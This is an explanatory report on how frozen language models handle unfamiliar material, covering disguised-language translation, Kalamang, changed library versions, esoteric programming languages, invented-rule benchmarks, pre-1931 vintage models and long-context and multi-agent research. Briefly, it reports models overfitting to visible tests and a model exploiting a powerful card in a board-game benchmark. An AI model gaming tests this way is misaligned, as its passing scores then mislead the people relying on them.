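Ciphers also remove the shortage of test material. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten languages, including German, Turkish, Hindi, Telugu and Vietnamese, by consistently replacing each vowel with another vowel and each consonant with another consonant. They presented the disguised text to GPT-5.1 as a newly discovered language with an invented name. Because the original languages are well documented, they could check the results with reliable dictionaries, automatic grammar tools and their own fluency.

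One of the test passages begins, in Spanish, *Mi hermano vino y desmanteló todo*, meaning "My brother came and dismantled everything". In the disguised version, which goes by the name Serra, this becomes *Ñi golñífó difó q yokñífjota jóyó*. The fullest version of the prompt contains the following:

1. A statement that Serra is a newly discovered Romance language, with an instruction to reply only with the translation.
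2. Three translated examples, which software chooses because they share words with the passage.
3. A word list, which gives "my" for *ñi*, "brother" or "sibling" for *golñífó*, and "came" or "wine" for *difó*.
4. A grammatical note on each word. *Golñífó* is a masculine singular noun, and *difó* is a verb in the past tense. *Yokñífjota* is also a past-tense verb, with the dictionary form *yokñífjotil*.
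5. A short description of the grammar, which says that the subject comes first, then the verb, then the object.

The word list translates *difó* as the Spanish *vino*, which can mean either "came" or "wine". The grammatical note marks *difó* as a verb, so here it means "came". With the word order from item 5, the model can then assemble "My brother came and", followed by the list's translation of *yokñífjota*. If the list lacks that word, the software looks up its dictionary form, and if that is missing too, it uses the entry with the most similar spelling. This can cause serious errors, as when a passage about "parasocial relationships" came out as "paranoid relationships" because the list had no entry for the right word.

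Without any materials, GPT-5.1 mistranslated a disguised French sentence about the same brother into fluent English about a house that was small and dark but warm in winter.

Bafna and colleagues graded the translations by having a language model list the errors in each one. A minor error adds 5 penalty points, a major one 10 and a critical one 25, and the total is capped at 25. With the full prompt, only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations out of English got less than the maximum penalty. The same method looked much better when scored with chrF on a sample of five languages. The disguised texts averaged 42 into English, against 61 for the undisguised originals and 26 for the prompt with no materials.

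The grading is severe because the test passages are whole paragraphs, and a single critical error gives a passage's translation the lowest grade. Bafna and colleagues checked a small sample of grades and found the grader too strict about style, but agreed that most translations out of English were unusable. They also reviewed outputs in four languages by hand and concluded that translation in either direction was not good enough for practical use.

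A letter-swapping cipher is easy to break with enough text, and a model that broke it would just be translating Spanish. To check whether GPT-5.1 could do this, Bafna and colleagues told it that the text was enciphered and gave it steps for deciphering it. The model usually guessed the hidden language was English, recovered almost none of the original text and translated no better than before. A stronger model might break the cipher, and testing it would then require a different way to disguise the Spanish.

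### Why reading is easier than writing

A Kalamang sentence from Aycock and colleagues' paper shows the reason for the gap between 11.9% and 1%. *Bal se sorat na* means, word by word, "dog already fish eat". A model with a word list can translate this as "the dog ate the fish" without knowing any Kalamang grammar, because its weights make dogs that eat fish far more probable than fish that eat dogs. Its English will also be fluent no matter how little it has understood.

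To write the sentence, the model has to know that the verb goes last and that the fish needs the ending *-at* to mark it as the thing eaten. The word list contains neither fact. If the model leaves the ending off, its training gives it no way to notice the mistake, because it has seen hardly any correct Kalamang sentences. Bafna and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Better materials made the English translations more accurate but improved their fluency little, while translations out of English averaged more than 25 penalty points for meaning and more than 25 for grammar.

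Idioms make writing even harder. The model translated "In other words" into a disguised French phrase that means roughly "inside other words", where a French speaker would say *autrement dit*. It also translated "firm" in "a firm famous for sausage" as "farm", because the word list gave the wrong sense of the word.

Bafna and colleagues tried two remedies:

- A nearly complete word list, which they simulated by running each word through Google Translate. This helped considerably into English, most of all for German, but translations out of English remained poor or nonsensical.
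- A detour through a related language. They translated the English into ordinary Hindi and asked the model to go from there into disguised Marathi. Word order improved in all three languages where they compared it by hand, since Hindi and Marathi arrange sentences alike and share many idioms.

A frozen model that reads a language better than it writes it can still be useful to people who only need it to read. In three further tests with multiple-choice questions in the disguised languages, GPT-5.1 did best when it translated the question into English first and then answered in English.

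### Training the skill and not the language

Marmonier and colleagues' fine-tuned model learned to handle French rules but got worse at Latin. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to use whatever dictionary and examples it is given, in any language. They used two small open models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The training languages included four varieties of Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland, and seven others from around the world, but not Kalamang.

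Every prompt contained dictionary entries, a few translated sentences and, where available, passages from a grammar. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the reference translation. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write several translations of the same sentence, scores each with chrF, and compares it with the others:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is a translation's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If four attempts score 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the best attempt gets +1.4, the worst −1.4 and the middle two zero. The update makes the best attempt more likely and the worst less likely. The reference translation is used only to compute the score, so the model is never given the correct words to memorise and improves by finding them in the prompt.

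The table gives average chrF for the larger model on a scale from 0 to 1, always with the full prompt.

| Training | Romansh varieties used in training | Kalamang | Five unseen languages, including Kalamang |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 | 0.256 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.286 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.516 | 0.346 | 0.27 |

The Romansh scores are for translation into German, and the others are for translation from English. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on the languages used in training and on two other Romansh varieties. On the unseen languages as a group, it did worse than no training at all, because the model had stored much of the training vocabulary in its weights. With the materials removed from the prompt, the fine-tuned model still scored 0.46 on the Romansh varieties used in training, while the other model fell to 0.30.

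Šnajdr and colleagues also repeated the training, leaving out one part of the prompt each time. The score for translation into Kalamang fell from 0.346 to 0.263 without the dictionary and to 0.273 without the example sentences, but only to 0.332 without the grammar passages. This matches what Aycock and colleagues found with a much larger model and a different method.

Some caution is warranted because chrF was both the training reward and the test score, so a model could learn to match more letters without getting the meaning right. No Kalamang speaker judged the results. The sample outputs are encouraging, though. For a sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold", the reinforcement-trained model wrote that Rustam wants to wash and feels cold, while the fine-tuned model wrote that he wants to wash his hands.

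The best score, 0.346, is also low in absolute terms. It equals 34.6 on the usual scale, well below Gemini 1.5 Pro's 59.1, though the small model had only a few pages of material for each sentence rather than a whole book. The method is promising for frozen models because a developer can use it before release to train a model to use dictionaries, a skill that still applies to new languages after the weights are fixed.

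### How far this carries to newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models that are now old. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and GPT-5.1 is more than a year old. Bafna and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to reply only with the translation, and they say they haven't tried step-by-step reasoning. Nobody seems to have published Kalamang scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

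The best recent evidence comes from puzzles at the International Linguistics Olympiad, where secondary-school students get a few words or sentences in a language they have never met, with translations, and have to work out the rules and use them to translate more. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 existing models on the five individual problems from the July 2026 contest, which included Komnzo, Iquito and Yélî Dnye. The organisers had kept the problems secret, and members of the official jury graded a selection of the answers by the rules they use for students.

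Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal. It worked out several interacting rules from the examples alone, and some of the tasks required writing in the new language. This goes well beyond GPT-4o-mini, which could apply one rule from a grammar but not two. Sánchez and colleagues also found that some models already knew something about the languages, but this didn't significantly help them.

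Small models did far worse. Sánchez and colleagues also held an open competition for systems that had to run on one modest graphics card within 30 minutes. The two systems the jury graded scored in the range of the bottom 5% of students. Automatic scoring understated this gap because it gave weak systems about 13 points more than the jury did. A 7-billion-parameter model had a chrF score of nearly 20, though only 2.6% of its answers were exactly right.

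However, an olympiad problem is much smaller than a language, and its makers ensure that it contains enough data to be solved. Materials for a real language may not contain enough. Many of the failures that Bafna and colleagues catalogued began with a word or sense missing from the word list, and reasoning cannot recover a meaning that was never supplied. An agent that compiled and corrected its own glossary might fill some of the gaps if its materials contain the answers.

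A model could in principle learn from raw text in the prompt instead, with no dictionary. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trained a transformer entirely on artificial data, with no text in any human language, and then had it predict Wikipedia articles in six languages. With its weights fixed, its predictions improved steadily as it read more. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 English words, they were still worse than those of ordinary language models, which train on trillions of tokens. The Kalamang grammar is about half as long as the text this model read, and most of the grammar is in English.

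Current models would therefore probably read Kalamang much better than 2024 models did, because they can reason about the examples and use their knowledge of English. It is harder to guess how well they would write it, since they would still have only a few thousand sentences to learn from, and fewer than 200 people could say whether the result was right.

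## Can a model work in a programming language or technical system newer than itself?

A frozen model with a code interpreter can test its guesses about an unfamiliar system by running code and reading the result. The translation experiments didn't allow this, because only a Kalamang speaker can check a Kalamang translation. The least unfamiliar case is a new version of software covered in the model's training data.

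### Calls to the old version

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The names of a library's functions and settings change between versions. In Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, the violin-plot function used to have a setting called `bw` for the bandwidth, which controls how much the chart smooths the data. Version 0.13.0 replaced it with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for a violin plot in version 0.13.0 with a bandwidth of 1.5. The model wrote `bw=1.5` and failed the test.

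A model tends to write a function call in whichever form is most common in its training data. By the time a setting changes, people have usually published years of code that uses the old one. If a model's training ended before the change, its data won't include the new setting. Even a model trained later may learn both settings and still write the old one, much as most models that had learned Vietnam's new addresses kept giving the old ones.

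Misra and colleagues studied models whose training data probably covered both the old and new library versions. The original *GitChameleon* (2024) had 116 problems. Its successor has 328, covering 26 Python libraries and versions released between 2014 and 2023. Each problem depends on a documented change that breaks older code. The prompt states which version to use, and hidden tests run the model's code with that version installed.

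Without help, the best models solved about half the problems. The table shows the percentage solved in three settings. In the middle column, retrieval-augmented generation supplied the three closest pages of library documentation. In the last column, the model got a second attempt at the problems it had failed, after reading the error from a small visible test.

| Model | No help | With documentation | After reading the error |
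|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 58.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8 | 56.1 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0 | 56.7 | 61.3 |
| Grok 3 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 67.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 61.3 |

Documentation helped only modestly, partly because the three pages the search returned included only about half of the relevant material. The models might have done better with exactly the right page, but Misra and colleagues didn't report that test.

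Errors helped more in all five models, probably because an error appears exactly where the model's memory is wrong. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to `bw` still working. If `bw` works, the code fails only 2% of the time, through some other mistake, and if it doesn't, the code always fails. After one failure, the probability should drop to about 15%, which is (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1). Few sentences in a manual would change it as much, and the model doesn't have to find the right page first.

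The last column may overstate how well the method works, however. When GPT-4o-mini's chart failed the test, the error message included the two correct settings, and error messages in everyday programming are often less helpful. Models also overfitted to the tests they could read. After the second attempt, GPT-4.1 passed 76.8% of the visible tests but only 63.4% of the hidden ones.

New features were the hardest kind of change. Models solved 25% to 50% of these problems without feedback, compared with 55% to 65% of problems where a function kept its name but behaved differently. This may be because the names of new features appear in hardly any training code.

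*GitChameleon 2.0* does not show what happens with a library version released after the models' training cutoff, because Misra and colleagues deliberately chose versions that most of the models could have learned. With a later version, a model would have learned only the old call and would depend entirely on documentation and error messages. An agent would at least have both, since it can read the installed library's code and run it.

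### Languages that few people write

Changing one setting in a familiar library leaves the rest of the programmer's knowledge intact. To find out what models do when very little of it carries over, researchers use esoteric languages, which people design as puzzles or jokes and almost nobody uses for real work. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, chose five:

- Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of numbers and change them one step at a time.
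- Befunge-98 lays a program out on a grid, and the computer can read it in any direction.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds every program by applying a few basic functions to one another.
- Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 GitHub projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace and 11 as Shakespeare.

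The Brainfuck program `,>,<[->+<]>.` is supposed to add two digits. It reads two characters into neighbouring cells, then repeats the part in square brackets, which moves 1 from the first cell to the second, until the first is empty. It then prints the second cell. Given 2 and 3, it prints the letter "e", because computers store those characters as 50 and 51, and their sum, 101, is the code for "e". Putting 48 minus signs before the final full stop fixes this by reducing 101 to 53, the code for the character 5. A sum of 10 or more needs two digits, and a program that can print those is far longer.

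Somebody who had read the manual could easily make this mistake. A reader can identify it from the output, which is exactly 48 too high.

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems, such as adding two integers, checking whether brackets balance and counting primes. The strongest models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. They also tested five models, including GPT-5.4, on the esoteric languages, with the full documentation in the prompt. No model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of these languages, with any prompting style, and all the solved problems were in the easiest quarter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

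Examples help more when the language resembles a familiar one. In an earlier study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Sharma and Chopra reported that examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%.

GPT-5.4's typical errors depended on how rare the language was. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote programs that ran but gave the wrong output, because it moved to the wrong cell or turned the wrong way on the grid. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they could start. Some of its Whitespace programs contained visible characters, and in some of its Shakespeare programs, characters spoke before they had come on stage.

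### What a workspace adds

These results looked like strong evidence that a frozen model can't learn a strange programming language from its manual. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on the same problems, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session. It could edit files, run programs without limit, and submit up to three answers per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, solved in each study.

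| Setting | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of interpreter feedback | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Agent with its own workspace | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The weights were the same in every row, so the improvement came from how the model could work. More detailed test feedback doesn't explain it, because the agent was told only how many of the six hidden tests each submission had passed, while the model in the middle row was shown the expected and actual output of each failed test. An earlier attempt with agents did much worse. The EsoLang-Bench project page lists 13.8% on Brainfuck, by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as the best score at the time.

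Sharma and colleagues found the main reason in the agents' logs. On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly stopped writing either language directly. They wrote Python programs that produced Brainfuck code, ran the result and corrected the Python. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed, then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck and passed every test.

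A generator helps because Python keeps track of the cells, and the model can refer to each one by name. In raw Brainfuck, the model has to track which cell holds which number through thousands of symbols, and one mistake ruins everything after it. In Python, the model writes a helper that adds two cells and another that prints a number in decimal, tests each one, and reuses them in later problems.

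Sharma and colleagues tested whether this was the cause by running the agents on Brainfuck again with generators forbidden. They also tried two other languages in place of Python. The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved.

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
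| By hand | 27 | 29 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from having some familiar language to build in. Even by hand, the agents solved about a third of the problems, far more than GPT-5.4 did with documentation alone.

Weaker models didn't benefit much from tools. Averaged over the four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. All six scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in popular Python projects. More interpreter runs helped Opus, but Haiku still solved almost nothing in Brainfuck or Befunge-98.

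Sharma and colleagues also tried giving the weaker models the strong models' strategy. Written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them made little difference, and Sonnet solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. A small library of working helper code, with no solved problems in it, raised Sonnet's total to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5 to 53, but Haiku's only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently couldn't build the helpers themselves, since the advice alone didn't help them.

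An old model may be able to keep up with new programming languages by using good tools that other people publish, even if it couldn't have built those tools itself. Strange programming languages may also be easier for a frozen model than unseen human ones. The rules of Brainfuck are exact, so a model can translate Python into it mechanically and test every piece by running it. Kalamang has no equivalent test, and English can't be translated into it mechanically.

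Brainfuck is rare but not new. The training data almost certainly includes descriptions of it, and Sharma and colleagues say they can't rule out exposure. The problems are also short and standard, so the agents only had to express familiar algorithms in an unfamiliar form. A language designed to do something no earlier language could do would be a harder test.

*BC-Bench* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. It tests agents on a specialised language for ERP, the software companies use to manage accounts, stock and orders. GPT-4.1 solved about a quarter as many tasks as the best recent models, and about a tenth as many in all five runs. Some of that gap may come from differences between versions of the benchmark. Newer models have also had more chance to train on the language, so the comparison can't show how much they improved at learning it while working on a task.

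### Invented rules

Researchers can invent material to avoid testing a model on something it has already seen. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write or collect 500 documents containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have. Some describe invented things, such as the legal system of an imaginary country or a new programming language. Others alter real facts or come from obscure or very recent sources. The documents contain everything needed for 1,899 tasks, so models don't have to search for information. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

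One document is the manual for an imaginary drone delivery system. The user wants drone D-998 to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 in gusting wind, and insists on using a function that skips the safety checks, though the manual contains no such function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but its safe alternative left out a required request for airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination. It met two of the four requirements and so failed the task.

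The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Models did best on applying laws and regulations, where GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. They did worst on tasks where they had to work out a rule from data or simulate a system, solving about 12% on average. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the document in more than half of its failures and misapplied something in more than 60%. These overlap because one answer can contain several errors.

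The scoring makes these figures look worse than they would on an ordinary exam. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and a model must meet all of them to pass. To solve 90% of such tasks, a model whose errors were independent would have to meet each requirement 99.4% of the time. A language model also marks the answers, and human checkers agreed with it more than 90% of the time. But if it wrongly rejected 1% of the requirements that answers had met, it would fail about 15% of perfect answers.

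Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the failures in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but fully solved only 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by exactly one requirement each. Solving those too would have raised the share of tasks it fully solved to about 37%.

In about three-quarters of those single misses, the model missed a local rule about how to answer, not a fact. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a 40,000-token document describes a stream of numbered events, and the user asks for a log of anomalies. If a number is missing from the sequence, the log has to contain the exact phrase `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that notices the gap and describes it clearly still fails if it omits this phrase, which appears in the document but not in the user's question.

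Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods, including retrieval, reorganising the document and having the model criticise its own answer, but none beat the plain prompt by more than one percentage point. Retrieving passages related to "anomalies", for example, would probably miss a relevant formatting rule in another chapter.

Scores improved when the model listed the document's rules before answering, then checked its answer against the list and repaired any violations. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. The lists covered 94.4% of the requirements of this kind, so GPT-5.1 could find nearly all the rules when told to look for them. When given a list made for a different task, it scored lower than it did with the plain prompt.

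Most of the failures look like carelessness with long instructions rather than an inability to understand new material, which is fairly encouraging for frozen models. Tasks that require working out a rule from data are harder, because there is no written rule to list. Documents with pictures are also hard. The best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1 on *CLBench-V*, a test with images.

Most of the models in these tests date from late 2025, and there seem to be no published CL-bench scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The nearest recent evidence is Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which tests models on a relatively obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Models get the rulebook and a glossary and play ten times while keeping notes. Their result is the better of their last two scores, out of 21 objectives. Fifteen paid volunteers started the same task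 in the summer of 2026, and two dropped out.

Early models scored well below an expert and hardly improved with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, the leading models have on average beaten the median human, and they occasionally match the best one. Like the best human player, Astra found that one card let it bypass most of the travelling and fatigue in the game. Earlier models had used the card without realising how powerful it was. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

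### A model from 1930

The models that learned Brainfuck already knew dozens of programming languages. Vintage models are a much more extreme case because their training data contains nothing about computers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest known one, talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. The cutoff is 1931 because works from 1930 and earlier are out of copyright in the United States.

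They also trained a twin of talkie on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. According to the team's model list, talkie-lm, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of training computation, so the main difference is the text they were trained on. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

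Levine and colleagues measured how improbable talkie rated nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. They expressed this surprise in bits per byte, which is −log₂ p divided by the description's length in bytes, where p is the probability the model gives the whole description and one byte is about one letter. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, so it was about the same for events around 2005 as for those of the 1960s.

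*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several vintage models on text from before and after each one's cutoff:

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Bits per byte before | Bits per byte after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 | 1.40 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | 1899 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
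| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 (modern) | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.42 |

Llama 3.1 and talkie have almost the same ratio, although Llama 3.1's cutoff was at most three years before the comparison came out and talkie's was more than ninety years before. TimeCapsuleLLM has the oldest cutoff and the smallest ratio, partly because it predicts even old text badly. The ratio therefore seems to depend much more on whether an event falls after the cutoff than on how long after. That fits the levelling-off in talkie's results, but short descriptions of events are mostly in plain English, so it doesn't follow that a modern technical manual would be no harder than one from 1960.

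### Python without computers

Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to program from examples. They trained pairs of vintage and modern models of increasing size and tested them on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 100 attempts was correct.

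That is a generous rule. If a model has a chance p of being right on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^100

This is 63% when p is 1% and 95% when p is 3%. The test therefore shows whether the model can produce a correct program at all, not whether it can do so reliably.

The vintage models still did far worse than their modern counterparts, whose training data included code. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily with size. Every correct answer they gave was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

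The best example involves a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If a is 0 and z is 25, the encoding rule is

new = (old + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, which brings the count back round to a. The letter y is 24, so it becomes 29 mod 26, which is 3, the letter d. Decoding has to go the other way:

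old = (new − 5) mod 26

For d, this gives −2, which wraps round to 24, or y again. The model got this right by copying the encoding line and changing the plus sign before the 5 to a minus.

Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but the evidence is weak. The line of Python has three plus or minus signs, and only one of the three possible flips gives a correct program, so a model that copied the line and flipped one sign at random would be right a third of the time. This model had 100 attempts. Even very small transformers learn to copy from the prompt.

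Several other things make talkie hard to interpret:

- Some later text got into its training data. The model knows a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations, so its surprise at mid-century events is probably too low. That text is unlikely to have taught it Python.
- Computers transcribed the old pages badly. In controlled experiments, models trained on such transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Some of talkie's weakness is therefore a result of bad scanning.
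- The chat version had modern teachers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its answers during training, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, a blog post of the same name, points out that Mr. Chatterbox also needed modern models to create its conversations.
- At 13 billion parameters, talkie is small. The twin controls for size in the comparison, but neither model shows what a large one could do.

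Willison also asked the chat version to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image file written as code. The model replied that somebody had generated one in 1860 and described how the pelican sat. It had no concept of an SVG and nobody had explained it, so it treated the request as a question about history.

The most important limitation of talkie's Python test is probably that talkie had no interpreter and no training in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.4 failed nearly every Brainfuck problem when it had only the manual and a few examples, but solved 79 out of 80 with a workspace. Talkie's test is much closer to the first setting. An interpreter might not be enough for talkie, since Haiku 4.5 had one and still made almost no progress on Brainfuck. But the test doesn't show whether a capable model with no knowledge of computers could learn to program by trying things out.

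A larger vintage model would be a better test. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training one at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

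## Can sub-agents and tools read what one model cannot hold in its prompt?

The manual for an unfamiliar programming language fits easily into a prompt, but much other unfamiliar material is too long, such as a century of company records or the whole literature of a research field that began after a model's cutoff. Software can split such material among many prompts, have a frozen model read each part, and combine the findings. This works well when each part makes sense on its own, but much less well when one part's meaning depends on another.

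### Why a larger context window isn't enough

An archive of 50 million tokens, or roughly 37 million English words, would fill Claude Fable 5.2's million-token window 50 times. Even with a large enough window, a first question about the whole archive would cost $400 at the $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Follow-up questions would cost about $8 each with the 98% discount that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists for text the system has already processed.

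Those figures hold only if the price per token stays the same, which is optimistic. In standard attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so n tokens need about n²/2 comparisons, and fifty times as much text needs about 2,500 times as many.

Accuracy also falls well before the window is full. In the GraphWalks test, the prompt lists the links in a large network, and the model has to name every point a given number of links away from a starting point. Scores run to 100 and drop for missing or wrong names. The website Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. When it only had to name the points directly linked to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens, so the difficulty was more in following chains than in finding entries.

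Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, separated three things a model can do with a long prompt:

- Recall is finding a fact that the prompt states.
- State tracking is working out the result of a long series of changes, such as which cup hides the ball after many swaps.
- Pattern learning is inferring a tendency from many examples, such as predicting a chess player's next move from a record of that player's games.

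With 512,000-token prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models had near-perfect recall. When they had to track the state of cups, piles of coins or market orders, they often did no better than a simple baseline such as guessing, and many barely beat the baselines on pattern learning. Among models tested on shorter prompts, scores on state tracking and pattern learning fell by up to 80% as the prompt grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

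The fall in pattern learning is odd, because more examples should make a pattern easier to learn. It also matters a great deal for a frozen model, because working out an unfamiliar language or notation from many documents requires pattern learning, while looking up a council vote needs only recall.

Part of the weakness comes from the rules of the test. Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code, although an agent could track the cups with a ten-line program. Reasoning models often did worse than the versions they came from, partly because they ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

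The pattern appears on more than one benchmark. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on several simple tasks with prompts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) compares two ordinary language models with Jev, a model that chooses among given options instead of writing text. Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. Jev and the two language models all made the least use of evidence near the middle of the prompt.

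Prompt length itself may not be the main cause of lost accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports tests in which models had to look up a value in a prompt as the surrounding text varied. With neutral filler, four of five models stayed between 97% and 100% accurate. Adding one statement that gave a competing value for the same item made the drop in accuracy 9 to 110 times as large. The prompts were short by current standards (32,000 tokens at most), so the results are weak evidence about million-token prompts.

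Still, a real archive contains many rival statements. An archive that records the tram vote would also include drafts, amendments and the failed vote of 2019. If rival statements cause most of the errors, choosing what goes into each prompt should help more than enlarging the context window.

### A lead agent and its readers

One way to choose is to have a lead agent divide up the reading. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the procedure behind the Research feature in Claude:

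1. The lead agent studies the question, writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts the context off beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts several sub-agents, usually three to five at once. It gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on sources and a boundary that separates its work from the others'.
3. Each sub-agent searches, reads, judges what it found and searches again, all within its own context window.
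4. Each sends back a condensed account of its findings.
5. The lead agent decides whether it knows enough. If not, it starts more sub-agents.
6. A separate agent goes through the finished report and attaches a source to each claim.

On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the list and found the answers, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

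Anthropic found that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about fifteen times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Most of the gain may come from the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic doesn't report how Opus 4 alone would have done with four times the tokens, so the 90.2% gain doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork.

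Early versions of Anthropic's multi-agent system wasted effort in ways that would also be a problem when searching an archive. Some started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic also warned that, although teams of agents suited tasks with many independent parts, they worked poorly when every agent needed the same context.

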